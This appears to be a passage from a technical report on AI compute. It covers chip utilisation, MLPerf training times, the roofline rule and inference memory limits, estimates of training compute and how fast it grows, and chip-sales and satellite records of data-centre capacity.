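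Large runs combine all three, and mixture-of-experts models add a fourth, in which different chips hold different experts and send tokens to one another.

Utilisation falls as a developer adds chips, mostly because each group of chips has less to calculate but just as much to send. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trains on 16.8 million tokens per step, on groups of eight GB300s. With 1,024 GPUs there are 128 groups, and each calculates for 6.9 seconds and then spends about 0.35 seconds exchanging corrections over the network. With 16,384 GPUs there are 2,048 groups, and each calculates for only 0.43 seconds but still spends 0.35 seconds on the exchange. Sixteen times as many GPUs therefore make the step only about nine times as fast. Good software reduces this loss by starting to send corrections before the calculation ends.

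A larger batch would give each group more to do, and a correction based on more text is less noisy. Past a certain batch size, however, the extra text hardly improves the correction, so the model needs more text in total to reach the same quality.

In practice, utilisation may fall only slightly as chips are added. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it reported 43% utilisation on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384 with the same batch size. Broken parts also disrupted training, because one failed GPU can stop the whole run. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

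### Measured training times

MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, captures the combined effect of all these losses. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). A company that used an oversized batch to keep its chips busy would have to train on more text, which would lengthen its time.

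| Model | GPUs | Minutes | Round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 Vera Rubin | 4.14 | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | June 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 | June 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 1,024 Vera Rubin | 10.44 | November 2026 |

The November figures come from NVIDIA (2026), and the June ones from a Chinese news report, 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026). The tests cover only a tiny fraction of a real training run. The 1,024 GB300s used 137 GPU-hours, while DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours on older chips for the original model.

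NVIDIA reports a scaling efficiency above 97% from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs, so four times the GPUs gave about 3.9 times the speed. Scaling was much less efficient at the large end, judging by the two GB300 results. Eight times as many GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 only four times as fast, and used twice the GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because the runs belong to different rounds, and the software may have improved between June and November, which would exaggerate the loss of efficiency. A two-minute test is also an unusually hard case, since developers of real models can use larger batches and care less about finishing as fast as possible. Even so, a company that doubles its number of chips should expect somewhat less than double the useful training compute.

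快科技 reports that GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems of the same size, thanks to faster 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit. A count in H100-equivalents treats the two chips as equal because their 8-bit peak speeds are about the same, roughly 2.5 times that of an H100. Vera Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300, depending on the model. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3 with 1,024 GPUs, while the other six comparisons used 64 to 128, so part of the difference may come from better links rather than faster chips.

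MLPerf is much less informative about manufacturers other than Nvidia. *MLPerf Training v6.0* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Nvidia's entries in the June round used up to about 8,000 GPUs, while AMD's still used no more than eight. Google (2026) published ten results in November, some on its own Ironwood TPUs and the rest on Nvidia's GPUs. About 80% of the entries in the main division that month ran on Nvidia hardware. Companies also tune their software for the tests they enter, so the published times are closer to the best a machine can do than to what a typical customer gets.

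### The roofline rule

A simple rule shows how far memory holds a chip back:

**Attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it reads from or writes to memory. A roofline graph plots attainable speed against operations per byte. The line rises until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then goes flat. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends roofline analysis alongside tests with real models. If a real model runs well below the roofline, the software needs more work.

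A GB300 has an 8-bit peak of about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, a ratio of about 625 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations than this for each byte it moves to or from memory cannot reach the chip's peak speed.

Training does many more operations per byte. For example, multiplying one layer's matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 parameters by the data for 8,192 tokens takes 1.1 × 10¹² operations and moves about 200 million bytes (two matrices in and one out), or about 5,500 operations per byte. At that ratio, the GB300's memory could supply data for almost nine times the chip's peak speed, so arithmetic is the limit. Some smaller steps in training do only a few operations per byte, which is one reason real runs still fall well short of the peak.

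Text generation is very different because a model writes one token at a time. For a single user, a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits reads 70 GB of parameters and does 140 billion operations for each token, or 2 operations per byte. This limits the chip to 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 0.3% of its peak, and the user to 114 tokens per second. Serving many users at once increases the chip's total speed, because it can use each parameter it reads to compute a token for every user. With 100 users, the chip does 200 operations per byte and can reach 32% of its peak. It would reach the peak with about 310 users.

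But each user also needs memory. A model keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them at each token. With the design of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 16 GB at 8 bits per number. A GB300 that already holds the model has room for 13 such conversations. To generate the next token in all 13, it reads 283 GB and does about 18 operations per byte, which is 3% of its peak computing speed. An H100 that holds the model doesn't have room for even one such conversation.

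Long conversations of this kind are now normal. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a benchmark from sessions of coding agents and report that such work dominates demand for inference. Their sessions run up to a million tokens, and more than 95% of the input is text that the model has already processed and can take from its cache.

Linking many GPUs helps because it pools their memory. Mixture-of-experts models need this most. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so the average expert receives only one token in 32, and a system must serve 32 times as many users to get the same reuse of parameters. Wing VC cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's measurement of DeepSeek R1, a closely related model. B200 GPUs with the same peak speed each generated 941 tokens per second in a server with eight GPUs and 4,130 in a rack with 72.

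### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that tries to capture these effects. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI built the index because improvements in inference can be much larger than raw speed suggests.

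The index estimates, in GB300-equivalents, how much work each chip could do on a fixed workload of AI agents. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 provides about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, though its 8-bit peak speed is only 2.5 times as high. It also reports that the GB300 provides about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of the B300, which uses the same silicon in groups of eight.

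The memory taken up by the model helps explain how a chip with 3.6 times the memory and 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100 could reach a ratio of 25. If a model takes 500 GB, a server with eight H100s has 140 GB left for caches, or 17.5 GB per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20 TB left, or 281 GB per chip, 16 times as much.

Other tests give ratios of the same order. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays the recorded work of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed per megawatt of power. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports a large jump from Hopper, the H100's generation, to Blackwell, and an advantage for rack-scale systems. On that benchmark, NVIDIA puts the GB300 at up to 20 times the H200, which has more memory than the H100, but this figure is for the most favourable setting, which NVIDIA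 chose. However, the GB300 draws more power than an H200, so its lead per chip would be larger than its lead per megawatt.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with data on chip sales and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Since 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, capacity per unit of computing power rose by about 77%.

That extra growth probably won't continue at the same rate, because it comes largely from replacing one kind of machine with another. By the index, a GB300 has ten times the H100's inference capacity per unit of 8-bit speed. If the world had only these two chips, and the GB300's share of all computing power rose from 30% to 62% in a year, capacity per unit would rise by the observed 77%. Replacing every remaining H100 would then add only about another 50%. Growth beyond that would need another improvement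 in memory and links, which Vera Rubin may provide. Koparkar reports that it does more than ten times as much agentic work per watt as the previous generation, although this is again the manufacturer's own account.

The index also depends on its choice of workload. On short chats, which need little cache, an H100 would compare better with a GB300 than it does in the new index. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Is a compute crunch coming*, estimated that the world's AI chips, all running the same model, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025, depending on request length. It also found that inference capacity was more than tripling each year.

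A system's total output also depends on how quickly it must respond to each user. Nexithon Technologies describes an MLCommons test of Vera Rubin in which a system serving 1,536 requests at once generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user, and one in ten users waited more than nine seconds for their first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second and the total was 804. Both settings describe the machine fairly, although their totals differ by a factor of 61.

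### Peak speed as a measure of progress

*The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a 2026 essay, sets out why some analysts now want to stop summarising hardware by its peak speed. Real speed falls below the peak by an amount that depends on software, memory and how the chips are arranged. This gap mattered less when nearly all AI chips were GPUs or TPUs of similar design, because their real and peak speeds tended to rise together, but designs are now diverging. Cerebras and Groq keep the model in memory on the chip, and Groq's chips have no HBM, so a trend line for HBM bandwidth leaves them out. Nvidia, whose business depends on GPUs, paid a reported $20 billion to license Groq's technology. The essay proposes a separate forecast for each type of design, based on whatever currently limits it.

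According to Cerebras's figures, a WSE-3 reaches its peak speed under the roofline rule at about 6 operations per byte, while a GB300 needs 625. A single user's request therefore runs fairly close to the WSE-3's peak but leaves the GB300 almost idle, so the ratio of their FLOP/s is a very poor guide to how fast each will generate an answer.

Changes to software and storage can also make a system faster, and measures of the chip alone miss these gains. According to Wing VC, AMD's MI355X generated 192 tokens per second with one model in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after three changes to a piece of open-source software. Nexithon Technologies reports a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius gave a server with eight GPUs a shared store for its caches. The server then generated 3.7 times as many tokens, because 60% of its work in reading prompts had previously gone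 into recalculating text it had already processed.

This complaint predates the current variety of chips. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an earlier series of posts, warned that datasheets give peak values, and discussed an alternative measure from supercomputing that includes the links between machines. One commenter on the 2026 essay thought a common measure was still possible. In the commenter's view, chips with on-chip memory differ from others only in the location, size and speed of their memory, so the same accounting of operations and data movement can cover them all.

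Peak speed still works reasonably well as a measure of hardware for training. Memory is far from being the limit in large matrix multiplications, and well-run training jobs mostly reach 30 to 50% of peak, so assuming a typical value gives an error of less than a factor of two. Text generation can reach anywhere from under 1% to a large fraction of peak. Scaling laws also relate a model's loss to the number of operations used to train it, so forecasting how large a model someone could train requires a count of FLOP rather than tokens served. Most of the world's AI chips are also still GPUs and TPUs.

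Reinforcement learning may weaken this defence. The model has to generate the attempts it learns from, so part of its training is text generation and is subject to the same memory limits. MLPerf now includes a test of this kind, the Qwen3.5 run. Vera Rubin had a 1.4-fold advantage over the GB300 on that test, at the bottom of its range, so better memory and links have not yet made the generational gain there larger than in ordinary training.

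## Estimates of the compute used to train individual models

Analysts estimate the compute used to train a model by reconstructing its training run from papers, company statements and news reports. Hundreds of these estimates together indicate that training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year. The evidence is good up to 2024, but for 2025 it consists of three very large runs, and for 2026 there is almost none.

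### Counting operations, or multiplying chips by time

In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI used two methods to estimate training compute and tried both on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that did much to start the current era of neural networks.

One method counts operations. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images, 90 times over. One image takes 0.75 billion multiply-adds, each multiply-add is two operations, and working out the corrections triples the total:

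**1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP**

OpenAI estimated 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, probably using less rounded inputs. A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ per second.

The other method multiplies chips by time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two gaming GPUs with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, and OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation:

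**2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP**

That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7% more than the operation count. OpenAI estimated the compute for four other models both ways, and the results differ by 9 to 41%. It aimed for accuracy within a factor of 2 or 3, because it usually had to guess utilisation and papers often left out details.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since that requires no guess about utilisation. DeepSeek-V3, a model with good disclosure, shows how much that guess matters. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported would have yielded 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the chips' 16-bit peak, so utilisation was about 34%, near the low end of the usual range.

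When a developer discloses neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score. Epoch AI used this method for several models while searching for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The method assumes that the developer was about as efficient as its competitors, so it overestimates compute for a developer with better algorithms. The estimates also cannot be used to study how ability depends on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* therefore marks which estimates come from benchmarks, which from hardware or cost, and which from the developer's own report.

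### From a 3.4-month doubling to a factor of five a year

OpenAI chose 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. Their training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. It rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017.

Better chips explained part of this, but OpenAI gave more weight to researchers who found ways to use many chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs with speeds of 1 to 2 trillion FLOP/s. Large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs with speeds of 5 to 10 trillion FLOP/s. Even the largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, so developers could still spend much more.

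The 3.4-month doubling time depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's ratio implies that training the program took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A list that Epoch AI published in 2025 gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, over 200 times less. The lower figure is almost exactly what the network updates alone would have required: 3.1 million updates, on 2,048 board positions each, at about 10¹¹ FLOP per position. It apparently leaves out the self-play games that generated those positions, which used most of the compute. The lower figure would mean that compute rose only about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every six months.

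Estimates from larger samples also showed slower growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. For the 98 systems from 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.6 months, or 4.4-fold growth a year. Starting in late 2015, a few companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Compute for these larger models grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months.

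Sevilla and colleagues argued that OpenAI had fitted one line to both groups, and that the line became steeper as large-scale systems entered a small sample. The same mixing could explain the opposite finding, from 2021, that growth had stalled, which was based on GPT-3 using only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. But Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of the large-scale group by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical test, and had little confidence in the distinction.

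A 2024 update by Epoch AI replaced that grouping with a simpler rule that counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Growth in these models' compute slowed around 2018 to 4.2-fold a year, or 3.3-fold with two AlphaGo systems included. Compute for notable language models grew faster, at 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, mostly because they started small. The largest language models caught up with the rest of the field around mid-2020, when GPT-3 appeared, and their compute then grew about fivefold a year.

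| Sample | Period | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5-fold |
| 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4-fold |
| 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold |
| Ten largest models at each date, without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold |
| 428 notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.7-fold |
| Leading language models | since 2020 | 5-fold |

Epoch AI's headline estimate for the 428 models is that training compute grew 4.4-fold per year, although its regression gives 4.7-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. For leading language models, its interval is 4 to 6.

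Growth rates are much more reliable than the individual estimates behind them, because the trend covers such a wide range of compute. If every estimate for the newest models were three times too high, apparent growth of fivefold a year over six years would have been 4.2-fold a year.

### How much of the growth is money

According to Epoch AI, training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the observed rate. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 76% of the growth (log 3.5 ÷ log 5.2).

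However, the compute trend starts in 2020, while the price-performance trend starts in 2023. An earlier and more detailed study, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), found slower growth in costs. It examined 41 models from late 2015 to 2023 and estimated that costs rose 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

One method estimates the cost of a training run by adding the cost of its energy to the value its hardware loses during the run. Hardware loses about 32% of its value a year as better chips appear, so a chip worth $30,000 at the start of a 100-day run would add about $2,650 to the cost. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although its hardware cost $800 million to buy. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubles the estimates but hardly changes their growth, which is then 2.5-fold a year.

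The result is more sensitive to the treatment of Google's TPUs, whose prices Cottier and colleagues had to estimate from production costs. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew 3.0-fold a year. The compute of the ten largest models grew 4.2-fold a year, and spending accounts for 61% of that growth if the TPU models are included and 77% if they are excluded. Three-quarters is therefore near the top of the plausible range, but spending accounts for more than half of the growth on any of these figures.

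Better chips still mattered a great deal. Improvement of 1.49-fold a year compounds to about 11-fold over six years, so without it the same budget would have bought a training run one-eleventh the size. Developers might also have spent less if each dollar had bought less compute.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI also divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips used in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. These rates correspond to the shares of 40%, 33% and 27% that Grunewald and Phenicie cite. Among the five largest models at each date, the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth.

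The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers disclose different details for different models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold, close to the direct measurement. Utilisation may also have contributed, as it rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with an estimate, though the interval includes zero growth. The result also depends on the starting year, since chip speed grew 1.6-fold a year if the series begins in 2017. The difference is probably due to the arrival of tensor cores around then.

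Cost estimates provide a check on the physical breakdown of compute growth. More chips and longer runs together raised the number of chip-hours 2.6-fold a year. If spending rose 3.5-fold a year, each chip-hour became about 35% more expensive annually, which closely matches the 35% annual rise in the price of Nvidia's flagship chip from 2016 to 2022. The match is partly luck. If spending instead rose 2.4-fold a year, the lower estimate, chip-hours became slightly cheaper.

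More recent data show slower growth in the length of training runs. Epoch AI found that run length grew 1.4-fold a year among 38 leading language models since 2020. This trend cannot last much longer because runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense.

Developers can increase training compute without adding hardware by running the same chips for longer. If training compute grows fivefold a year and runs lengthen 1.4-fold, the computing power used at any one time in the largest run grows only about 3.6-fold. This figure reflects the growth in developers' hardware needs better than the fivefold figure does, and it is close to the 3.3-fold yearly growth in chip sales from 2022 to 2025.

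### Gaps in the record

Epoch AI's broad trend covers only "notable" models. A model qualifies if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use it. The database held more than 2,700 models at the time of the analysis, of which 428 were notable, dated from 2010 or later, and had a compute estimate.

These rules can bias the trend in both directions. Papers take years to collect citations, so small recent models from universities may be missing, which would make growth look too fast. Commercial models are left out if nobody can estimate their compute, which would make growth look too slow. Epoch AI notes that the true number of models above 10²³ FLOP, a modest size today, could easily be four times its projections. The trend for the largest models depends less on which small models are included, but leaving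 out a single very large model can change it considerably.

In 2018 OpenAI could confirm most of its estimates with the researchers who had trained the models. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports, and it gives its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP its lowest confidence grade, with a margin of a factor of 31 either way. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow the hardware to 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, this gives a range of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

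Shortly afterwards, Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025). At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $40 million buys about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though its estimate may well be based on the same remark. Even this much information is rare for newer models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

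The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still named it as the largest in September 2026. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, estimated at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, had been the largest for 14 months until three models passed 10²⁶ FLOP within five months in 2025: Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶, GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ and Grok 4.

Those three runs fit the earlier trend. The record grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and at the same rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The fitted rate of 5 is higher partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Without xAI's two models, the rate up to GPT-4.5 would be 3.9. The 2025 data therefore support continued growth of about fourfold or more a year, but they come from only two companies, neither of which published full details.

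No comparable estimates exist for 2026, so a fivefold growth rate for that year is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows roughly ten-thousandfold growth since 2020, but at fivefold a year that growth would take 5.7 years, reaching only to late 2025. If the trend had continued, the largest run would now be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Grok 4. If nobody has trained a larger model than Grok 4, growth since GPT-3 has averaged only 3.1-fold a year. It seems unlikely that nobody has, since chip supplies have kept growing and leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier of larger Anthropic models.

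The largest models are also not always the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Fivefold growth would have meant 56 times as much. Grok 4 itself was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

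### What reinforcement learning does to the count

The main reason for that gap is a change in how developers train models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that OpenAI increased the compute used for pre-training, the long first phase of predicting text, by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which covers everything after it. New methods of reinforcement learning then made post-training far more productive.

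In Epoch AI's illustration of the effect, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI probably reduced pre-training in this way for GPT-5, because it faced pressure from competitors and lacked the time or data to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary.

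If post-training compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI quotes as one estimate, the two are equal after eight months and total training compute has only doubled. After a year, post-training compute is ten times pre-training compute, and the total has risen elevenfold. Developers can therefore make large gains at first with little increase in total compute, but continuing to scale post-training at the same rate then requires the total to rise steeply. Those later increases may also yield smaller gains. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

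Both methods of estimation work less well for reinforcement learning. An analyst can estimate pre-training compute in FLOP by multiplying parameters by tokens by 6. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and developers rarely disclose how many attempts it generates. If the model generates four attempts for every one that the developer trains on, and all are equally long, each training token requires 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 FLOP per parameter, more than twice the pre-training figure.

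Estimating compute by multiplying chips by time is harder for reinforcement learning because text generation has low utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, but only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. Its appendix gives a lower range of 1 to 10%. An analyst who applied the usual 40% to a reinforcement-learning run whose true utilisation was 5 to 20% would overestimate its compute by a factor of two to eight.

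Analysts also have to decide what to include in the total. Epoch AI's list gives 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3 alone, so the later training made up about 15% of R1's total. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the compute used to train the large model could arguably count towards the smaller one's total. If Epoch AI treated a language model's practice attempts as it seems to have treated AlphaGo Zero's practice games, the 14 FLOP in the example above would fall to 6.

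## Chip sales and data-centre records: the growth of world supply

Few public estimates of training compute extend past mid-2025, but records of the world's AI hardware run to November 2026 because chipmakers report revenue every quarter and satellites photograph building sites. These records indicate that the largest data-centre site has grown faster than total AI chip sales since 2024.

### From revenue to chip counts

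Nvidia reports its revenue from "compute", which covers GPUs and some server parts but not networking. Its executives also say roughly how much came from each generation of chip. Epoch AI estimates unit sales by dividing each chip's share of revenue by its approximate price. In spring 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $4.6 billion in revenue from the H20, a less powerful variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. At about $11,400 each, that comes to roughly 400,000 chips.

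Epoch AI's model can be checked against the figures Huang reported, which were 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell GPUs. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its overestimate for Hopper partly offsets its underestimate for Blackwell, so its total in H100-equivalents is about 7% below Nvidia's.

The estimate for Google's TPUs is based on the revenue of Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for $12 billion. At an average of $4,300 per chip, Google's share comes to about 2.8 million TPUs.

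The method has failed badly at least once. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, based largely on satellite-based estimates of two data centres and a guess at how many chips Amazon kept elsewhere. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times that figure, outside the margin of about 1.5 times either way that Epoch AI gives for most of its estimates. The error hardly affected the world total, because the overcounted chips made up about 4% of the computing power in the dataset. Figures for the Chinese company Huawei are also weak, because they rest on analysts' counts, which range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips for 2025.

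The sales dataset covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon. Epoch AI says chips from the first five make up the large majority of world capacity. The dataset leaves out chips sold before 2022 and still counts retired chips. Neither matters much while sales grow this fast. About 90% of the computing power in the dataset up to September 2025 comes from chips sold in 2024 or later.

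### Reconciling the growth rates

Epoch AI puts the growth in chip sales at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This average combines a sixfold rise in 2023, when H100 sales took off after the release of ChatGPT, with slower growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. All three rates describe sales in each period rather than the total stock of chips.

Adding up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026 gives the stock as well:

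| Third quarter of | Sold in the quarter (H100-equivalents) | Growth in a year | Total sold since January 2022 | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 0.07 million | | 0.19 million | |
| 2023 | 0.39 million | 5.3-fold | 1.04 million | 5.4-fold |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5-fold | 4.98 million | 4.8-fold |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9-fold | 16.5 million | 3.3-fold |

The stock grew 3.3-fold in the last of these years, so Epoch AI's description of the 3.3 figure as growth in total capacity happens to be right for that year. The calculated growth for earlier years is too high because the total starts from zero in 2022.

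The long-run average is uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year. Refitting the quarterly figures gives 3.4-fold a year with the unfinished last quarter of 2025 and 3.9-fold without it, so the published rate may be too low. However, the 3.9 is partly inflated because Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the data only in 2024. Epoch AI's own table gives these companies 25% of production in the first quarter of that year, although Epoch AI expected their addition to have little effect because it put their share at that point below 10%. For Nvidia and Google alone, the rate is 3.5-fold a year.

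An older estimate by Epoch AI does measure a stock, but only of Nvidia's chips. That stock grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019. The rate is lower mainly because it includes several years before the boom.

It is unclear whether growth has slowed again since 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant. Sales growth also tends to jump when a new generation of chips arrives. For Nvidia and Google together, the computing power sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2024 and 3.1-fold in the following year, when Blackwell replaced the H100. The next jump should come from Vera Rubin, but Nvidia had recorded no revenue from it by July 2026. A lull before a new generation looks like the start of a lasting slowdown, but a few more quarters of data should show which it is.

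### From delivery to operation

Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, before the buyer has mounted them in racks, connected them to power and cooling, and tested the whole system. Estimates of the lag between delivery and operation are mostly assumptions. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, assumed three months. Company statements do not establish the lag either. Amazon, for example, described its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean delivered or running.

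A constant lag between delivery and operation reduces the amount of computing power in use without changing its growth rate, but a lengthening lag also slows growth. If the stock of delivered chips triples in a year while the lag goes from three months to six, operating capacity grows only 2.3-fold, because only chips delivered by the middle of the year are running at the end of it. A shortage of power or finished buildings could therefore slow the growth of usable compute well before the shortage affected Nvidia's revenue.

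### Satellite images, permits and power

Data-centre records come closer to measuring the compute in use, because they show when each building starts to operate. Epoch AI finds sites through news, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for permits and company filings. If it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates the power available to the computers by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it infers the power from the cooling equipment visible from above, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the chip-based method is more reliable, and about 80% of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

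Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows one site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to SpaceXAI (called xAI before SpaceX acquired it). Land clearing began next to an existing building in February 2025. A September image showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts (MW), and gas turbines that were not yet fully connected. By October the turbines looked connected. SpaceX's later stock-market filing described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips drawing 210 MW, which matched the cooling estimate. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the cluster was equivalent to 278,000 H100s. Estimates of the site's power for June 2026 were about 830 MW based on the filing, 850 MW based on the cooling equipment and 900 MW based on the turbines.

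This agreement is reassuring for sites with detailed filings, but many sites have none. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images. SemiAnalysis sells a rival model to companies.

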